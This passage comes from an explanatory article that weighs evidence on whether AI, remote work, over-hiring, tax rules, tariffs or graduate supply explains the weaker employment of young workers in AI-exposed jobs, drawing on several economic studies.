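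They also treat the continued widening as evidence against interest rates as the cause, because rates stabilised and then fell. This argument is weakened by the fact that a single cut in hiring takes years to work through an age group. Suppose a company hires 25 people aged 22 every year and all of them stay until they turn 26, so it always has 100 workers aged 22 to 25. If it cuts hiring to 20 a year in late 2022 and changes nothing else, it has 95 young workers after one year, then 90, 85 and 80. The shortfall grows for four years although the company made only one decision. In practice, people leave early and companies hire at other ages too, so the adjustment would be faster.

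Data from the next few years should therefore be more informative than data from the last few. The gap should stop widening by about 2027 if a one-time cut in 2022 or 2023 caused it, but should keep widening as the tools improve and spread if AI is the main cause.

### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

Many technology companies hired heavily in 2021, when customers were spending more online and interest rates were low. Frank and colleagues note that job advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. A company that had hired too many people would hire less, or lay people off, even if AI did not exist.

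If over-hiring and higher interest rates in the technology sector were the main cause, the young-worker gap should be mostly in technology jobs and firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their estimate was essentially unchanged when they removed computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they then removed technology firms. High-tech industries are also too small to explain what happened to graduates generally. They employ about 5.6% of American workers and roughly one in ten of those with degrees, according to *Class of 2026* (2026) from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank.

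Excluding technology firms from the data doesn't rule out over-hiring as a cause, because banks and consultancies may have over-hired too. But employment of people aged 35 to 49 in jobs exposed to AI kept growing, so over-hiring can explain the gap only if employers corrected it almost entirely by hiring fewer beginners.

Over-hiring is a better explanation for what happened to software developers. SIEPR cites research showing that job advertisements for developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to July 2026. That is about what one would expect once companies had finished correcting their earlier over-hiring, but it would be surprising if AI were steadily eliminating the need for developers. The new advertisements may still be mostly for experienced people.

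### The tax treatment of software research

Section 174 of the US tax code used to let companies deduct the full cost of research, including software developers' pay, in the year they spent the money. From 2022, they had to spread the deduction for US research over five years.

Suppose a start-up has $1 million in revenue and spends all of it on developers. It has made no profit, but the new rule spreads the deduction over five years, starting halfway through the first, so the company can deduct only $100,000 that year. It therefore owes 21% tax on $900,000, or $189,000. It can deduct the rest in later years, but it may run out of cash before then.

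The tax change could have reduced hiring in 2022, since the timing fits and it made developers in particular more expensive. Frank and colleagues list it as a possible cause but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment. It can't explain the similar fall in junior hiring in Britain, Canada and Australia, or the decline of AI-exposed jobs outside technology. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025. The timing of the recovery in job advertisements for developers is consistent with that change, but the overall gap for young workers continued to widen.

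### Remote work and offshoring

Remote work is the strongest alternative explanation to AI, because it would also hurt young people most. Beginners learn partly from colleagues noticing their mistakes, which is harder to do at a distance. Employers with remote staff therefore have a reason to prefer experienced workers, whom they can recruit from a much larger area. In 2019, fewer than 4% of American workers lived more than 50 miles from their workplace, whereas more than 12% of new hires now do, according to Forked Lightning.

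Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They found that the jobs most suited to remote work are largely the same as those most exposed to AI (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77). Studied separately, remote work and AI each seem to have reduced juniors' share of new hires by around 5 percentage points by 2025 in jobs with much higher exposure (by two standard deviations). When they estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

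Separating the effects of AI exposure and remote work depends on jobs that rank higher on one than the other. Lawyers can easily work from home but are less exposed to AI than that would suggest, while receptionists are more exposed than their limited scope for remote work would suggest. Junior hiring fell more in jobs like lawyer than in jobs like receptionist. Lambert and Schindler also found that employers that offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors, so their evidence does not depend only on which jobs could be done from home.

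In the payroll data, however, allowing for remote work reduces the Stanford estimate only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Young workers also did worse in AI-exposed jobs that people generally can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in juniors' share of hires.

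The two teams used different data and definitions, and neither approach is clearly better. Lambert and Schindler cover four countries but infer seniority from job titles and work histories in online profiles. The payroll records give workers' actual ages but cover only one company's American customers. Until someone works out why the results differ, remote work remains a serious alternative explanation.

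Evidence from one large company shows how remote work can reduce junior hiring. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, found that the company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. After the offices reopened, it went back to hiring them, except on teams whose members worked in different places. Interest rates and AI are unlikely to explain that difference between teams at the same company.

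Emanuel and colleagues estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. That rise was small. Average unemployment among graduates under 29 went from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, so remote work would account for about 0.4 points. The New York Fed (2026) puts unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 at 5.6% in March 2026, up from 3.6% in March 2019. Remote work was well below its pandemic peak by then, so a further increase can't explain why graduates' prospects have worsened recently.

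Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other. Deming argues that working from home pushed companies to put more of their work into shared documents, support tickets and chat messages, which later made that work easier to hand to AI. He cites research finding that firms that adopted remote-work technology during the pandemic were more likely to invest in AI afterwards. If he is right, a calculation that attributes the effect on jobs to only one of them will be misleading.

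Offshoring threatens many of the same jobs, since a company that can employ a programmer working from home in Ohio can also employ one in India. But offshoring should reduce demand for experienced staff too, because moving their higher-paid jobs saves more money. It also can't easily explain the decline among receptionists and bank tellers. At the firms that adopted Copilot, hiring in India slowed at least as much as at home.

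### A larger supply of graduates

More graduates competing for the same jobs could raise graduate unemployment even if employers' demand for graduates did not fall. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* points out that the unemployment rate is particularly poor at separating increased competition from lower demand, because it depends on how many people are looking for work.

A larger supply of graduates might help explain why so many are struggling to find work, but it can't explain why employers have fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI. More graduates should lower starting pay and increase the number who are employed. In the payroll records, employment fell in exposed jobs and there was no clear effect on starting pay.

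Employers may also have become less interested in new graduates in general, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted their schooling. This possibility is the biggest problem for the Stanford study, because comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts its estimate from 17.9 points to 9.1. In the sample of firms that begins in 2021, the same comparison cuts it from 19.3 points to 5.9, and the result is no longer statistically significant.

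Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the smaller estimate is better if education stands for some separate problem in the graduate job market. They say the larger one is better if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, because controlling for education would then remove part of the effect they are trying to measure.

A problem specific to graduates wouldn't explain the similar gap between more and less AI-exposed jobs that mostly don't require degrees. But in occupations where more than 70% of workers are graduates, employment of young workers fell overall and exposure made much less difference. The comparison is also uneven, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

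Frank and colleagues found that, after ChatGPT appeared, graduates got their first jobs slightly faster if their courses had covered more of the skills AI has. If AI had made those skills worthless, these graduates should have done worse. But students choose their courses, and those who choose programming or statistics may differ from others in ways that also help them find work.

### Tariffs and general uncertainty

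The United States announced its broadest tariffs in April 2025. By that July, young workers in exposed jobs were already 15% behind, so tariffs came too late to explain most of the gap. Tariffs should also hurt manufacturers more than accountants, at least at first. Research by Lodefalk and colleagues, described in ProMarket, found slower hiring of the youngest workers in exposed jobs in Sweden, where American tariffs and tax rules are unlikely to be the main cause.

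Uncertainty can reduce hiring in any industry, because a company unsure of next year's sales can avoid both laying off workers and recruiting new ones. EPI considers the low overall hiring rate a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. Torsten Slok of Apollo makes a similar argument about the lack of hiring and firing, according to Fortune (2026).

This is a better explanation of why young people in general are struggling than of the gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs. Young people's employment grew in less exposed jobs, so employers were still willing to hire them for some kinds of work.

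In *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, economists at the St. Louis Fed tried to compare the effects of overall demand for labour, demand for AI jobs, the decline in manufacturing, the shrinking foreign-born population and changes in women's federal employment. Higher Ed Dive reports that they connected about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18-to-24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. This does not show that AI took those jobs, because an advertisement for someone with AI skills shows only that an employer wants to use AI, and such advertisements became more common in the same years that hiring slowed for other reasons.

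### Job cuts that pay for AI

AI can also cause layoffs without doing any of the work if a company cuts staff to pay for chips, data centres or AI researchers. Atlassian and Autodesk both linked their job cuts to investment in AI.

A company that cuts jobs to pay for AI investment isn't AI washing, because it might have kept those workers if it weren't investing in AI. But it may drop their work or give it to the remaining staff instead of having AI do it.

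The kinds of jobs cut can help distinguish layoffs made to save cash from those made because AI has taken over the work. If AI is the cause, the cuts should be concentrated in jobs whose tasks it can do, and output should hold up with fewer people. A company that needs cash will cut wherever it can save the most with the least harm to the business. Autodesk's cuts, for instance, were mostly in sales.

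Payroll savings can cover only part of the cost of a large AI programme. If each job costs $150,000 a year, Oracle's 21,000 job cuts would save about $3.2 billion annually, while a single large AI data centre can cost several times that. A company may therefore be cutting staff partly to reassure investors that it is controlling its other costs.

Job cuts made to pay for AI also complicate the research. A study that compares jobs by their exposure to AI will miss these cuts if they fall equally on exposed and unexposed jobs. Studies that compare firms will correctly attribute the cuts to AI, but readers may think that AI replaced the workers. The distinction matters because, if investors lose patience with AI spending, a company that cut staff to pay for it could afford to hire again, whereas one whose AI does the work would not need to.

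### How economists weigh the evidence

The researchers who are most sceptical of AI's role mostly make limited claims. Lambert and Schindler say their findings concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025 and don't rule out large effects of AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet accept that AI could still reduce entry-level work in future. Frank and colleagues claim only that several other causes were already having an effect before ChatGPT, and don't claim to know which mattered most.

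The reviewer for Brookings says it is premature to claim that AI is harming particular groups of workers. Occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in how much employers over-hired, how easily people can work remotely, how much the occupations depend on immigrants, and how much tariffs hurt them. The reviewer adds that new technologies usually take years to affect employment statistics, and that researchers and journalists may overestimate the threat because AI can do much of their own work.

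That was a sensible judgment of the early studies. But the argument that AI is too new to have had an effect weakens each year, and the better evidence from Copilot's scheduled contract reviews doesn't depend on comparing exposed occupations with others.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI having begun to affect entry-level employment. They emphasize their finding that young workers' employment fared worst in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, a pattern that remote work would not obviously produce. When Brynjolfsson told Fortune, "Whatever it is, it's not going away," he was more cautious about the cause.

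Deming argues that remote work weakened entry-level hiring first and AI then weakened it further. This explanation fits the dates better than blaming either one alone. He suggests that studies of AI's effects would do better to start from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, than from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only 5.4% of American firms had adopted AI by early 2024, so most studies that start with ChatGPT's release include more than a year in which few employers used AI.
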